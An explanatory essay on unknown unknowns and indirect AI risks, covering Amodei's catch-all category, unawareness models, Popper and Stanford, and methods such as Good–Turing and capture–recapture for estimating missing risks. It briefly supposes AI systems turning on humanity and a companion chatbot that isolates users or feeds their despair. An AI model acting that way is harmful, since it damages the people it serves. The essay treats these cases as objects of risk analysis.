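# Unknown unknowns and indirect AI risks: why no list is complete, and how illustrative scenarios can guide monitoring

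## What unknown unknowns and indirect AI risks are

An unknown unknown is a possibility that the people assessing a risk have not thought of, so they cannot even ask how likely it is. The idea comes up wherever planners prepare for something new, including in weapons programmes, financial regulation, environmental policy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In AI, it mostly concerns indirect risks, which are harms that follow from the changes AI brings to science, the economy or daily life, without an AI attacking anyone or a person misusing one.

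In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. Four of the worries are specific. The geniuses might turn on everyone else, terrorists might use them to cause destruction, a dictator or a company might use them to seize power, and their peaceful work might put masses of people out of a job or concentrate wealth. Amodei calls the fifth category "a catchall for unknown unknowns", particularly things that go wrong as an indirect result of AI's benefits. He worries that if AI packs a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade, the problems that come with progress may arrive just as fast.

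An exhaustive list is impossible by the nature of unknown unknowns, he writes, so he gives three "illustrative examples for what we should be watching for":

- Rapid advances in biology could lengthen lives, raise human intelligence or alter human biology within a few years, and could go badly wrong, for instance if people made smarter also became less stable or more hungry for power.
- AI could change daily life in unhealthy ways without attacking anyone, through addiction to AI conversation, new religions that AIs invent, or people who let an AI tell them what to do and say at every moment.
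- People could fail to find purpose in a world where their worth no longer rests on the economic value they produce.

Amodei attaches no probability to any of these, and says early in the essay that nothing in it should convey certainty or even likelihood.

### The grid of known and unknown

Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, made the term "unknown unknowns" famous at a Pentagon press briefing on 12 February 2002. According to his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, a journalist had asked about reports that no direct link existed between Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered that there are things we know we know, things we know we do not know, and "the ones we don't know we don't know". Examples from the memoir fill three cells of the grid below. The wording in the fourth cell, the unknown known, follows *Black Swans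 and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff paper. The paper mentions this category but sets it aside as irrelevant to its subject.

| | People have the question in mind | People do not have the question in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **They have the answer** | Known known: gravity makes an object fall | Unknown known: something people grasp by instinct without being aware of it |
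| **They lack the answer** | Known unknown: the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme | Unknown unknown: before September 2001, hijackers using airliners as missiles |

The phrase is much older than the briefing. Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to a 1969 Senate hearing on defence spending, which dealt with the difficulty of setting a production price before engineers had finished developing the weapon. He also found an apparent use in the *Social Work Journal* of 1950 but could not confirm it. By the early 1970s engineers called such surprises "unk-unks". Gilbert Fitzhugh, who chaired a presidential panel on defence, used the term before a Senate committee in testimony that Acquisition Talk's *You can't place a price on an unknown* (2021) reprints. He said that research engineers can plan for some unknowns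 from experience, but others turn up anyway. He concluded that nobody can price an unknown, least of all when development may take ten years.

Rumsfeld first heard a variant of the phrase from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when the two sat on a commission on ballistic missile threats in the late 1990s. Members worried that some intelligence briefers concluded an activity was not happening when they simply had no information about it. Several countries' missiles then proved more advanced than the briefers had thought. People who watch for harms from AI can make the same mistake, because the absence of recorded harms is weak evidence where nobody has looked. But speakers can also abuse the idea, as Rumsfeld's 2002 remark shows. He was replying to a question about missing evidence, and an appeal to unknown unknowns can excuse the lack of evidence for almost any claim. Some unforeseen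 harms probably exist, but that is no reason to believe in a particular one.

Whether an event counts as unknown can depend on the observer. Barth and Schreft cite Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan" for unpredictable events with extreme effects, and who pointed out that the attacks of September 2001 were a black swan for many people but not for those who planned them. Barth and Schreft want a definition that does not vary with the observer. They reserve the term for events outside prior experience that overturn the common understanding of how the world works, even if somebody had contemplated them.

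For monitoring, the relative reading seems more useful, because it allows that somebody may already know what the assessors are missing. *Unawareness*, a survey of economic models (Schipper, 2014), gives the example of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, but has never thought of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. A prospective buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each knows what the other has missed but not what they have missed themselves, and both would find out if they talked frankly. Teachers or nurses who see the effects of AI every day and a risk team at an AI company may likewise each know something the other has missed.

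### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

"Uncertain" is a loose word, and it covers three conditions that call for different preparation.

Under risk, a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) tied such probabilities to groups of similar cases. He said people calculate them, as with the throw of a die, or estimate them from past records, as an insurer does with house fires.

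Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, a person can see the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them. For example, an employee whose firm has a new owner knows that he may keep her department or close it, but she has no record of similar takeovers from which to calculate the odds. Knight attributed the difficulty to uniqueness, because a one-off situation belongs to no group of cases that anyone could count. He added that this doesn't change how people act when a single case is at stake. They treat their opinion as if it were a ratio of successes to trials and act on it. The employee can still put the chance of closure at sixty per cent and start looking for another job.

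Someone who is unaware of a risk cannot estimate it, even badly. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical study of unawareness, Steele and Stefánsson describe a person who reasons impeccably about careers on the features she has in mind, such as pay, hours and prestige, but overlooks health. This is different from judging the risk to her health to be small, because she makes no judgment about it at all.

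Barth and Schreft observe that Knight never states whether the possible outcomes are known under uncertainty, although he implies that they are. However, at the end of a list of the elements of uncertainty, he added, "for completeness", occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

Schipper describes unawareness as "lack of conception rather than the lack of information", and the distinction has an exact form. Write K(E) for the set of states of the world in which a person knows of an event E, and U(E) for the set of states in which she is unaware of it. Unawareness requires two failures together:

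U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E)

She does not know E, and she is unaware that she does not know it. The employee with the new owner also lacks knowledge, but she is painfully aware of it.

Two further conditions look just as reasonable. Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a specific event, and anyone unaware of an event is also unaware of her own unawareness. Schipper reproduces a short proof by Dekel and colleagues that the usual model of knowledge cannot satisfy all the conditions together. In that model, the set of possible states is fixed, the person is unsure which state is real, and she knows whatever holds in all of them. Suppose she is unaware of E. Then she is also unaware of her unawareness, so by the formula she does not know that she does not know of it. But nobody in any state knows that she is unaware of E. Her not knowing it therefore holds in every state, so in the model she does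 know that she does not know it. The contradiction disappears only if U(E) is empty, meaning that she is never unaware of anything.

Unawareness differs from extreme uncertainty. A planner cannot represent it by spreading probabilities more thinly over the same outcomes, and economists have had to build models in which people are aware of different sets of possibilities. The Unawareness Project, a research programme on the subject, holds that people make their biggest decisions, including whom to marry and which laws to pass, without being aware of all the possibilities, and that there is still no tractable general theory of how to make such decisions.

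Steele and Stefánsson use a deliberately broad test for unawareness. A person is unaware of a possibility if she could not factor it into her current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This includes absent-mindedness, such as forgetting to consider health when choosing a career, and cases where nobody has the necessary concept. Early industrialists could not have considered a global greenhouse effect, because the science of their time had no such concept. A colleague's question can fix absent-mindedness in a minute, but awareness of the greenhouse effect took much longer. Scientists discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity might change the climate, and the danger became relatively widely known only in the 1970s. A list of possible AI harms may have gaps of either kind, and inspecting the list will not reveal which kind it has.

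### What makes an AI risk indirect

The greenhouse effect is also a good model of an indirect harm. The steam engines worked, and their owners wanted power and profit rather than to cause harm, but the technology's success led to the damage.

People commonly sort harms from AI into accidents, misuse and structural risks. In an accident, a system does something its makers did not intend. In misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm. A structural risk arises when AI changes the incentives or circumstances in which people act. For example, two rival states that fear each other's faster weapons might give themselves less time to decide whether to fire, which could lead to war even if neither state wants war and no system malfunctions.

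Indirect AI risk overlaps heavily with structural risk, and the two differ in emphasis. Discussions of structural risk focus on pressures between actors, which often lead to an accident or misuse. Indirect risk also includes changes that AI causes when nobody is under pressure. For example, a safe, cheap drug that added decades to life could strain pensions and keep the same people in office for half a century, even if the AI that helped to find it, the laboratory and the regulator had all behaved well.

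Indirect harms need not be unknown, either. Mass unemployment is an indirect AI risk, yet Amodei discusses it at length under its own heading because he can describe how it might happen. And an AI might attack people in a way nobody has imagined, which would be both direct and an unknown unknown. Being indirect and being unknown still tend to go together, probably because an attacker has an aim. Planners can work out what a terrorist might do from what he would want, but an indirect harm gives them no aim to reason from.

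A companion chatbot is a hard case for the definition. Suppose that a company builds one to be agreeable and to hold people's interest, and that a lonely user talks to it for hours every day, drops his friends and gets steadily worse. The chatbot has done what its makers built it to do, and the user consented at every step. Amodei puts harms of this kind in the catch-all. They come about "via normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions", and he sees early hints of them in concerns about suicide, about romantic attachment to AIs and about "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that take hold in conversation with a chatbot. (Anthropic sells a chatbot too, so he is writing about his own industry's product.)

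Harm is indirect only when the product works as intended and nobody has grasped what it does to people. A product that directly hurts its customer can still meet this definition, which depends on the absence of attack and misuse, not on the number of causal steps. A workable test is whether the harm would have happened if the system had met its specification, and whether anyone knowingly used it for a harmful end. If the company had instructed the chatbot to steer distressed users towards help, and it fed their despair instead, that is an accident and the engineers have a fault to fix. If managers had seen data showing that heavy users deteriorate, and tuned the product for longer sessions anyway, the case is hard to tell from misuse by the company.

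This makes the classification depend on what the company knows, so the same chatbot can change category when an employee circulates a worrying analysis. Amodei's remedy would also change the classification. He wants developers to make sure that models act in their users' long-term interests, and once a developer has written that into the specification, a chatbot that isolates its user is malfunctioning. The definition still works in the hard case, but which risks it covers changes as people learn more.

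### Scenarios, indicators and watch items

The remaining terms concern what planners do once somebody has thought of a possible harm, and an example from Steele and Stefánsson shows how they fit together. A conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She asks only whether the moth will eat it. It does not occur to her that the moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants. (Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it did eradicate the cactus; some other introduced pest controls there ended badly.)

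Now suppose a colleague describes how the moth might run short of cactus, move to a native shrub and spread along the coast. This is an illustrative scenario, a course of events described as one example of a kind of harm. The colleague is not forecasting it or claiming that it belongs to a complete list.

To watch for it, the conservationist needs an indicator, a measurable quantity that is more likely to change if the harm is developing than if it is not. The total number of moths would be a poor indicator because it also rises when the release is going well. The share of native shrubs with larvae would be better. She then sets a threshold, the value at which a review or an action agreed in advance begins. For example, she might decide to halt further releases if larvae are found on five shrubs in a hundred. Once a named ranger is assigned to count every month, the moth's spread to native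 plants is a watch item, meaning a development under regular observation, with indicators, a threshold and someone responsible.

The ranger's count would still miss a disease that the moth carried to native insects, if nobody had thought of that.

Amodei's three examples are the start of this process. He says that society should watch for them and hopes that AI itself will help to anticipate such problems, but he does not say what to measure, at what level to act or who should do the watching. Writing the examples down also made them known unknowns, so they no longer belong to the category they illustrate. A planner who watches only these three does nothing about the rest of the catch-all, but dismissing them as mere examples leaves nothing to watch. Steele and Stefánsson offer some encouragement, noting that people do seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them, even though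 they cannot say what the surprise will be. The practical question is how much a planner can learn from three examples from an endless list.

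## Why no list of unforeseen risks can be complete

Amodei gives examples instead of a full list because nobody can write down an unknown unknown. That would be true even if there were no risks left to discover. Four other arguments, from philosophy, economics and arithmetic, also support the conclusion that no list can be complete, though some establish more than others.

### The definition

Nobody can list a possibility without having it in mind, so nothing on a group's list is an unknown unknown for that group.

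*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998), a paper in economic theory, gives the example of a doctor in the 1940s who was unaware of AIDS, in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, so the question alone would have turned an unknown unknown into a known unknown.

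The absence of unknown unknowns from a list doesn't show that any remain, because a group that had thought of every risk would also have a list without them. Expecting gaps in the list requires another reason.

People can also know that they are missing something without knowing what it is. Anyone who writes "something else" at the bottom of a list is in this position. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) includes the formula K∃pUp, where K means "she knows that" and U means "she is unaware of". The formula means that she knows there is some possibility p of which she is unaware. This is coherent, but KUp is not coherent for a particular p, because she would need to have p in mind to know that she was unaware of it.

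The argument has a gap, because a planner can refer to a possibility without having it in mind, for example as "whatever the night nurses have noticed and we have not". She can't estimate how likely it is or choose an indicator for it, but she can ask the nurses. So although she can't, by definition, list an unknown unknown by its content, she can list places where one might turn up.

### Popper on future knowledge

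The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to refute theories, such as Marx's, that claimed to foretell the course of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
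3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The same reasoning applies to harms. Some will depend on inventions that nobody has made yet, and if nobody can predict those inventions, nobody can predict the harms either.

The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Popper justifies on the grounds that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The post gives the internet as an example. Anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery.

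Popper accepted that this was not a logical proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. That proof appeared in *The Open Universe* in 1982. Amodei hopes that AI will help to anticipate problems. An AI ahead of human science could tell people about discoveries they would otherwise have made later, but if Popper is right, it could not predict its own later discoveries.

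The argument still allows a good deal of foresight. Popper said that it rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events. He accepted conditional predictions, which have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that scientists turn these into unconditional prophecies, such as the date of an eclipse, by adding a statement that the conditions hold. Over the long term, this works only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system comes close, but a society that absorbs a century of science in a decade does not. Without knowing how a drug works, a planner can still say that if it adds twenty years to people's lives, pension funds will pay out for longer.

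A larger gap separates Popper's conclusion from the claim that no list is complete, because anyone who has thought of a harm can list it, even without grounds to predict it. A novelist can describe a weapon decades before physicists know whether it would work, and a planner can list a harm that she thinks unlikely.

To close this gap, the argument needs the stronger premise that some discoveries use concepts people do not yet have. The philosopher Rescher (2012) defends this premise in *The problem of future knowledge*. He argues that Aristotle could not have understood genetics, nor Newton quantum physics, without learning the modern science from the ground up. People at an earlier stage therefore cannot predict the questions that later scientists will ask, let alone the answers.

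Rescher's claim is about detailed prediction in fields where the main innovations are conceptual. People may still foresee a harm in general terms, since "a longevity drug with bad social effects" covers many drugs that nobody has invented. Sandberg (2021) also argues in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk on the long-run future, that the Popperian critique goes too far.

If a harm depends on a new concept, nobody can describe it in detail until someone has thought of that concept. How soon such harms make a list outdated depends mainly on the pace of discovery. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a list that would otherwise have lasted fifty years could be outdated in five.

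### Unconceived alternatives

Neither the definition nor Popper's argument is evidence that people are missing anything now. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford looked for such evidence in the history of science.

Stanford was concerned with eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. Such an inference is only as good as the list of competitors. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already questioned whether we could ever know that such a list was complete: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

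In an example adapted from Holliday, an investor checks a firm for every kind of fraud he can think of, finds none and concludes that it is profitable. But the firm is running a more sophisticated fraud that he has never conceived of, so his checks did not rule it out. A safety team makes the same mistake if it rules out every harm on its list and then declares a product safe.

Stanford's "new induction" goes like this:

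1. In fundamental fields, scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that later scientists accepted.
2. The evidence available at the time supported those theories as well as it supported the ones scientists then held.
3. Today's scientists are in the same position.
4. So there are probably serious alternatives to today's theories that nobody has conceived of.

Newtonian physicists, for example, had no conception of the curved spacetime on which Einstein built general relativity. Somebody eventually fills each such gap, but others remain. As *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* summarises the argument, we should expect theories that nobody has yet conceived of to replace our current ones in the most fundamental fields.

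Stanford's claim applies to harms only by an imperfect analogy. It concerns the deepest parts of science, whereas many social harms involve familiar things like debt, loneliness and unemployment, which are easier to imagine than curved spacetime. But at most one of several rival fundamental theories can be true, while many harms can happen together, so a risk team may be right about everything on its list and still miss the harm that matters most. Early industrialists, for example, could have correctly listed burns, boiler explosions and smoke without foreseeing a more important harm.

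One objection is that science has improved. There are more scientists now, they have better instruments, and they share results more freely, so past failures of imagination may be a poor guide to present ones. In *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Sample reports a related point from critics, who say that particular circumstances explain why past scientists failed to conceive of their successors' theories. If Newton's followers missed curved spacetime because nobody had developed the geometry, we can learn little from their failure about physicists who have it.

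The objection weakens the third step, and it is a good reason not to assume that today's experts miss as much as their predecessors did. It's harder to see how it could show that they miss nothing. We can explain what earlier scientists lacked only because we now have it, so the explanation doesn't tell us what we lack. Much of the improvement has also been in testing ideas, which helps only once somebody has the idea. AI adds another difficulty because technology and society change while risk teams study them, whereas the law of gravity stayed the same while physicists got better at studying it.

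Stanford uses the induction against scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true. Sample instead asks what unconceived alternatives imply about scientists' obligations. This approach seems more useful for risk assessment too. A safety team cannot use a record of missed possibilities to identify which harm it has missed, but the record is a fair reason to ask how the team searched, who took part and when it last looked again.

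### The Dekel–Lipman–Rustichini theorem

The theorem makes precise the conflict between unawareness and the usual model of knowledge. In that model, Ω is the set of all possible states, and an event is any set of states. In each state, a person considers certain states possible, and she knows an event E if E holds in all of them.

Dekel and colleagues introduce the problem with a story in the style of Sherlock Holmes. If a man breaks into the house, the dog barks, and if a strange dog gets in, the cat howls. One night there is silence. Holmes concludes that nobody broke in, but Watson doesn't see that the silence means anything.

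| True state | What Watson hears | States Watson considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| a: a man broke in | The dog barks | a |
| b: a dog got in | The cat howls | b |
| c: nobody got in | Nothing | a, b and c |

Take the event {a}, that a man broke in. Watson knows it only in state a. In b he considers only b possible, so he knows that he does not know it. In c he can't rule out a, where he would know it, so he does not know that he does not know it. State c therefore looks like one in which Watson is unaware of {a}, and we might write U({a}) = {c}.

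We can test whether Watson is unaware of his own unawareness by applying the same test to {c}, the event that he is unaware of {a}. Watson never knows {c}, since even in state c he considers a and b possible. "Watson does not know {c}" is therefore true in every state, so he knows it in every state. He fails the test for unawareness of {c}, so he is aware of being unaware of {a}. Dekel and colleagues find this completely unreasonable, because Watson might know that he is missing something but should not be aware of exactly what it is.

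They then show that no cleverer choice of states would help. Their axioms are the three conditions on unawareness from the earlier outline of the proof, here with their names and exact forms:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E), the double failure of knowledge.
- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅, so she never knows that she is unaware of E.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), so she is unaware of her own unawareness.

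The usual model adds necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, the rule that she always knows whatever is true in all states. In symbols, the proof takes four steps:

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)), by plausibility applied to the event U(E).
3. ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω), because KU introspection makes K(U(E)) empty, and the complement of the empty set is Ω.
4. ¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

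So U(E) is empty for every E. Replacing necessitation with monotonicity, which means that if E implies F, anyone who knows E also knows F, doesn't solve the problem. A person who is unaware of even one event would then know nothing.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the model's use of the same states for both the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and the person's own. Someone who is unaware of a possibility should have less complete descriptions than the analyst.

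The theorem limits a kind of model. It does not prove that lists of risks are incomplete, because its premises do not concern how many harms are possible or how well anyone has foreseen them. Taken literally, the conclusion that nobody is unaware of anything would even suggest that every list is complete. The theorem matters in practice for risk assessments with the same structure, a fixed set of outcomes whose probabilities add up to one. However much an analyst refines the probabilities, no calculation inside the model will produce an outcome that she left out.

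Later researchers found several ways to restore unawareness to the models. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) proposed a more general model. It has several sets of states, ordered by how rich their vocabulary is (Schipper, 2011, *Preference-Based Unawareness*). Maps from richer sets to poorer ones erase whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express.

Suppose the richer set has four states, which describe whether a companion chatbot works and whether its heavy users lose their friends. The poorer set has two, which describe only whether the chatbot works. In reality the chatbot works and its heavy users are losing their friends, but the company's team considers only one state possible, the poorer one in which the chatbot works. In that state, "users lose their friends" is neither true nor false, because the poorer set's vocabulary cannot express it.

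Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, dispute that the theorem rules out standard models. Dekel and colleagues impose their axioms on every state, including states that an analyst may add only to describe what is in a person's mind. Fritz and Lederman find no argument for applying them so widely. If the axioms need to hold only in states that represent real situations, a standard model with three states can contain a person who satisfies them and is still unaware of something.

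Holliday objects to plausibility. If a person cannot possibly know an event F, then "she does not know F" is true in every state, so by necessitation she knows that she does not know F. Plausibility then implies that she must be aware of F. Everyone would therefore be aware of every event they could never know, which is hard to believe. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, blames necessitation instead, and removes the states in which a person is unaware from what she knows.

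The dispute over which assumption to drop matters little for a planner's list, because in all these models the analyst has to supply the possibility that the person hasn't thought of. The models can represent the company's team as unaware that users might lose their friends only because somebody outside the team has already thought of it.

### Combinations

Even people who know every relevant development may not have considered what happens when several occur together. Society might be able to manage a drug that adds decades to life, or chatbots that replace friends, but the two together could leave some people isolated for decades longer.

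Harms can come from developments acting together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of developments. Nobody has time to examine more than a small share of these combinations, so no list of examined combinations will be complete unless the set of developments is very small.

Twenty developments form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. They form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets of all sizes, including single developments and the empty set. A team that spent ten minutes on each, working eight hours a day, would finish the pairs in four days and the triples in about five weeks, but all the subsets would take more than eighty years. Each further development doubles the number of subsets, so thirty developments give over a billion.

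The doubling also means that omitting one development leaves half of all the subsets out of the analysis. If there are 21 developments and the team has listed 20, each subset it can form has a counterpart that adds the missing development.

A computer can generate all of the roughly one million subsets in a moment. Holliday's paper has an example in which a model with 37 possibilities generates exactly 2²⁰ events, and he recommends building the small model and calculating the events from it. Judging the combinations is harder. Most are probably harmless or add nothing to a smaller combination, and a sensible team would skip them. But to skip a combination safely, the team needs some idea of which developments affect each other, and it would be likely to skip a combination whose interaction is surprising.

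Formal models of unawareness usually leave out the difficulty of noticing combinations. In Holliday's model, a person who is aware of two events is automatically aware of the event that both happen, and he acknowledges that this assumes some logical sophistication. Real teams don't automatically notice such combinations. On Steele and Stefánsson's broad test, a team is unaware of a combination if it would have to reflect further before taking it into account, even if the team has already listed every part.

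The argument shows that most of the unexamined combinations will stay that way, however well the team knows the individual developments, but it does not show that any of these combinations is harmful.

### A complete list and an informative one

Adding the entry "something else" makes any list of risks complete, because it covers every harm the other entries leave out. Amodei's catch-all does this for his five categories. So the claim that no list of risks can be complete is wrong unless it is qualified.

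A planner can assign a probability to a catch-all entry such as "something else", but she cannot monitor it, because no indicator fits it. The entry covers harms that would raise a given quantity, harms that would lower it, and many that would not affect it.

A short proof by Fritz and Lederman helps explain why a person can be aware of a whole without being aware of its parts. Suppose that anyone aware of "E and F" is also aware of E and of F, and that anyone aware of an event is aware of its opposite. Now suppose someone is aware of an event E. As a set of states, E is the same as "E and Ω", where Ω is the set of all states, so she is aware of Ω. She is therefore aware of its opposite, the empty event. But the empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F", for any F, so she is aware of F too. The two assumptions therefore imply that anyone aware of one event is aware of every event.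 Fritz and Lederman conclude that for some important kinds of awareness, being aware of a combined event does not make a person aware of its parts. Likewise, in Holliday's model everyone is aware of Ω, but this does not make them aware of each possibility inside it. A planner who adds "something else" to a list of risks has thought of the remaining risks as a group, but may not have thought of any particular one.

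The catch-all reply is stronger when the list's entries are broad but still informative. A hospital could divide harms into those that raise its death rate and those that do not. This list is also complete, and the hospital can monitor the first entry by counting deaths. But a rise in deaths may come late and does not show what caused it, and every harm that kills nobody falls into the second entry. A list can therefore be both complete and somewhat informative, but a planner usually gives up some of one quality to get more of the other.

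The other reply is that a machine could, in principle, print every possible text of 500 characters, using 26 letters and a space. There are 27⁵⁰⁰ such texts, a finite number with 716 digits, and they include a correct description of every harm that anyone could describe in that space. If longer texts are allowed, the output is endless, but a machine that prints the shorter texts first still reaches every description eventually. Mathematicians call a collection enumerable if some procedure would eventually list each of its members, and in this sense describable harms are enumerable.

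Nobody could use the machine's output, because for every true warning it would also print the denial, countless false warnings that read just as well, and far more gibberish. Readers would need to judge which harms are possible and serious to pick out the warnings that matter, and if they could do that reliably, they would hardly need the machine. They also wouldn't understand some of the true warnings, just as Aristotle could have read a correct paragraph about genetics without knowing what it described.

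A language model is a far better source of scenarios than this machine, because most of what it writes is intelligible and much of it is plausible. It can help a team notice things its members had overlooked, and it may help sort the results. The team still needs a reason to trust the sorting, and a longer list of plausible scenarios is not evidence that the list is complete.

The claim that unforeseen risks cannot be enumerated is therefore true only in a narrow sense. People cannot write a list of specific harms, each described well enough to watch for, and have good reason to believe that it leaves nothing out. Such a list could be complete by luck, but its writers would have no way of knowing. People can add a catch-all category to a list, and a machine can print every possible description, but neither method produces a list of specific harms to watch for. The claim has not been proven,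 but it is supported by the record of what past experts missed, the likelihood that some discoveries will need new concepts, and the fact that there are more combinations than anyone has time to examine.

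## Estimating how much a list leaves out

People can sometimes estimate how much is missing from a list without being able to name any of the missing items. Biologists do this for species they have not yet caught, and software engineers do it for bugs their inspectors have missed. Both look at how often people have found the same thing twice. The higher the share of repeats, the less there probably is left to find. This reasoning works well for things that turn up repeatedly but badly for harms that happen only once, which include some of the changes that worry Amodei.

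### The chance that the next harm is new

Suppose that a health service has collected 400 reports of harm linked to AI. Staff sort them into 150 types, and 60 of these types appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to his wartime colleague Alan Turing, is the number of types seen once divided by the number of observations. The chance that the next report will be of a new type is therefore about

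60 / 400 = 15%

To see why, imagine shuffling the 400 reports and reading them in order. The last report will be of a new type only if no other report shares its type, which is true of 60 of the 400. So the last report has a 60 in 400 chance of being new, and the next report to come in should have about the same chance.

The Good–Turing estimate is slightly too high on average. If type i has probability pᵢ, then after n reports the average chance that the next one is of a new type is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, while the estimate averages Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The difference is less than 1/n, which is a quarter of a percentage point for 400 reports.

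The staff can make this estimate without any idea what the new type will be. But they can't use it to work out how many types they have missed, because ten unseen types or ten thousand could account for the 15%. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound for that number in 1984, using the types that appear exactly twice. If there are 30 of these, the bound is 60² / (2 × 30), so at least 60 types are probably still unseen. Neither figure reflects severity, so the next new type might be a mild annoyance or the worst harm in the record.

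Both figures also depend on how the staff sort the reports. If they used five broad types, such as "physical harm" and "financial harm", probably no type would appear only once, so the estimate would be zero. If they treated every report as its own type, the estimate would be 100%. They should settle the sorting rules before counting, and they can't compare their figure with one from a service that sorts differently.

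To describe beliefs about things a person has never thought of, Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, labels future discoveries only by the order in which they first turn up. A person can't bet on an unknown harm by name, but she can bet that the next report will be of a new type, or that the third type she meets will turn up again before she meets a fourth.

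Schipper's main condition on such beliefs is that order should not matter. For example, a known type followed by a new one should be as likely as a new type followed by a known one. He also considers two further conditions, under which the chance of a new type depends only on how many types and reports there have been so far, and the chance of a known type depends only on its own count and the number of reports. The statistician Sandy Zabell showed in 1997 that these conditions lead to a rule with two parameters:

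chance that the next report is of a new type = (αK + θ) / (T + θ)

T is the number of reports so far, and K is the number of types among them. The parameter θ reflects how strongly the person expected new types at first, and α reflects how much each new type found leads her to expect more.

The rule works like an urn holding coloured balls for the known types and a black ball of weight θ for novelty. A coloured ball, once drawn, goes back with another of the same colour. A black ball goes back with two more balls, a black one of weight α and one of weight 1 − α in a new colour.

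Older rules are special cases with α = 0. The biologist Warren Ewens published one in 1972, and setting θ = 1 in his rule gives one that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. Applied to the health service's record, the rules give very different answers:

| Rule | α | θ | Chance that report 401 is of a new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan | 0 | 1 | 1/401, or 0.25% |
| Ewens, with θ set at 20 | 0 | 20 | 20/420, or 4.8% |
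| Two-parameter rule | 0.4 | 1 | 61/401, or 15.2% |

With α = 0, the chance of finding a new type next doesn't depend on how many types have been found so far. Someone who had met 150 types would expect the same chance of novelty as someone who had met three, which is hard to accept. The last row uses α = 0.4 because 60 of the 150 types in the record appear only once, and in this model that share settles near α as the record grows. With this value, the result nearly matches Good–Turing.

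A long record can therefore guide the choice of α. But Schipper notes that historical data on creativity are limited, so he treats the parameters as a person's beliefs, which her choices between bets would reveal. For society-wide harms, the estimate depends largely on what the person believed beforehand.

These methods also assume that the reports come from a stable source. Schipper says the order condition might be justified if each round of sampling follows a similar procedure. But reports on chatbots depend on the current products and users, and a new model could change both within a month. If new kinds of harm are becoming more common, an estimate from old reports will be too low.

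One-off harms break the assumption completely. A society can stop needing most people's work only once. If that change goes wrong in a way nobody has thought of, there will be only one observation, and earlier counts of chatbot complaints will not have measured the danger. Good–Turing suits harms that happen to many people separately, such as a new form of dependence on a chatbot, because the first few cases can come early enough to help.

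### Comparing two lists

Planners often have lists of possible harms instead of a record of actual ones. If two teams made their lists separately, the overlap gives some idea of how much both have missed.

The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches 40 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 30 fish, and 12 of them are marked. Since 40% of the second catch is marked, she infers that she marked about 40% of all the fish, so the pond holds about 100.

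Now suppose that one team lists 40 risks, another lists 30, and 12 risks are on both lists. The calculation is the same:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams have named 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different risks, which leaves an estimated 42 on neither list.

This method assumes that a risk's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. Real teams tend to violate this assumption because they read the same papers, attend the same conferences and hire people with similar training. Suppose the two lists shared 24 risks instead of 12 because both teams had read the same report. The estimated total would drop to 50. The teams would have named 46 risks and would conclude that they had missed only four. If the second team had copied its entire list from the first, the estimated number of missing risks would be zero.

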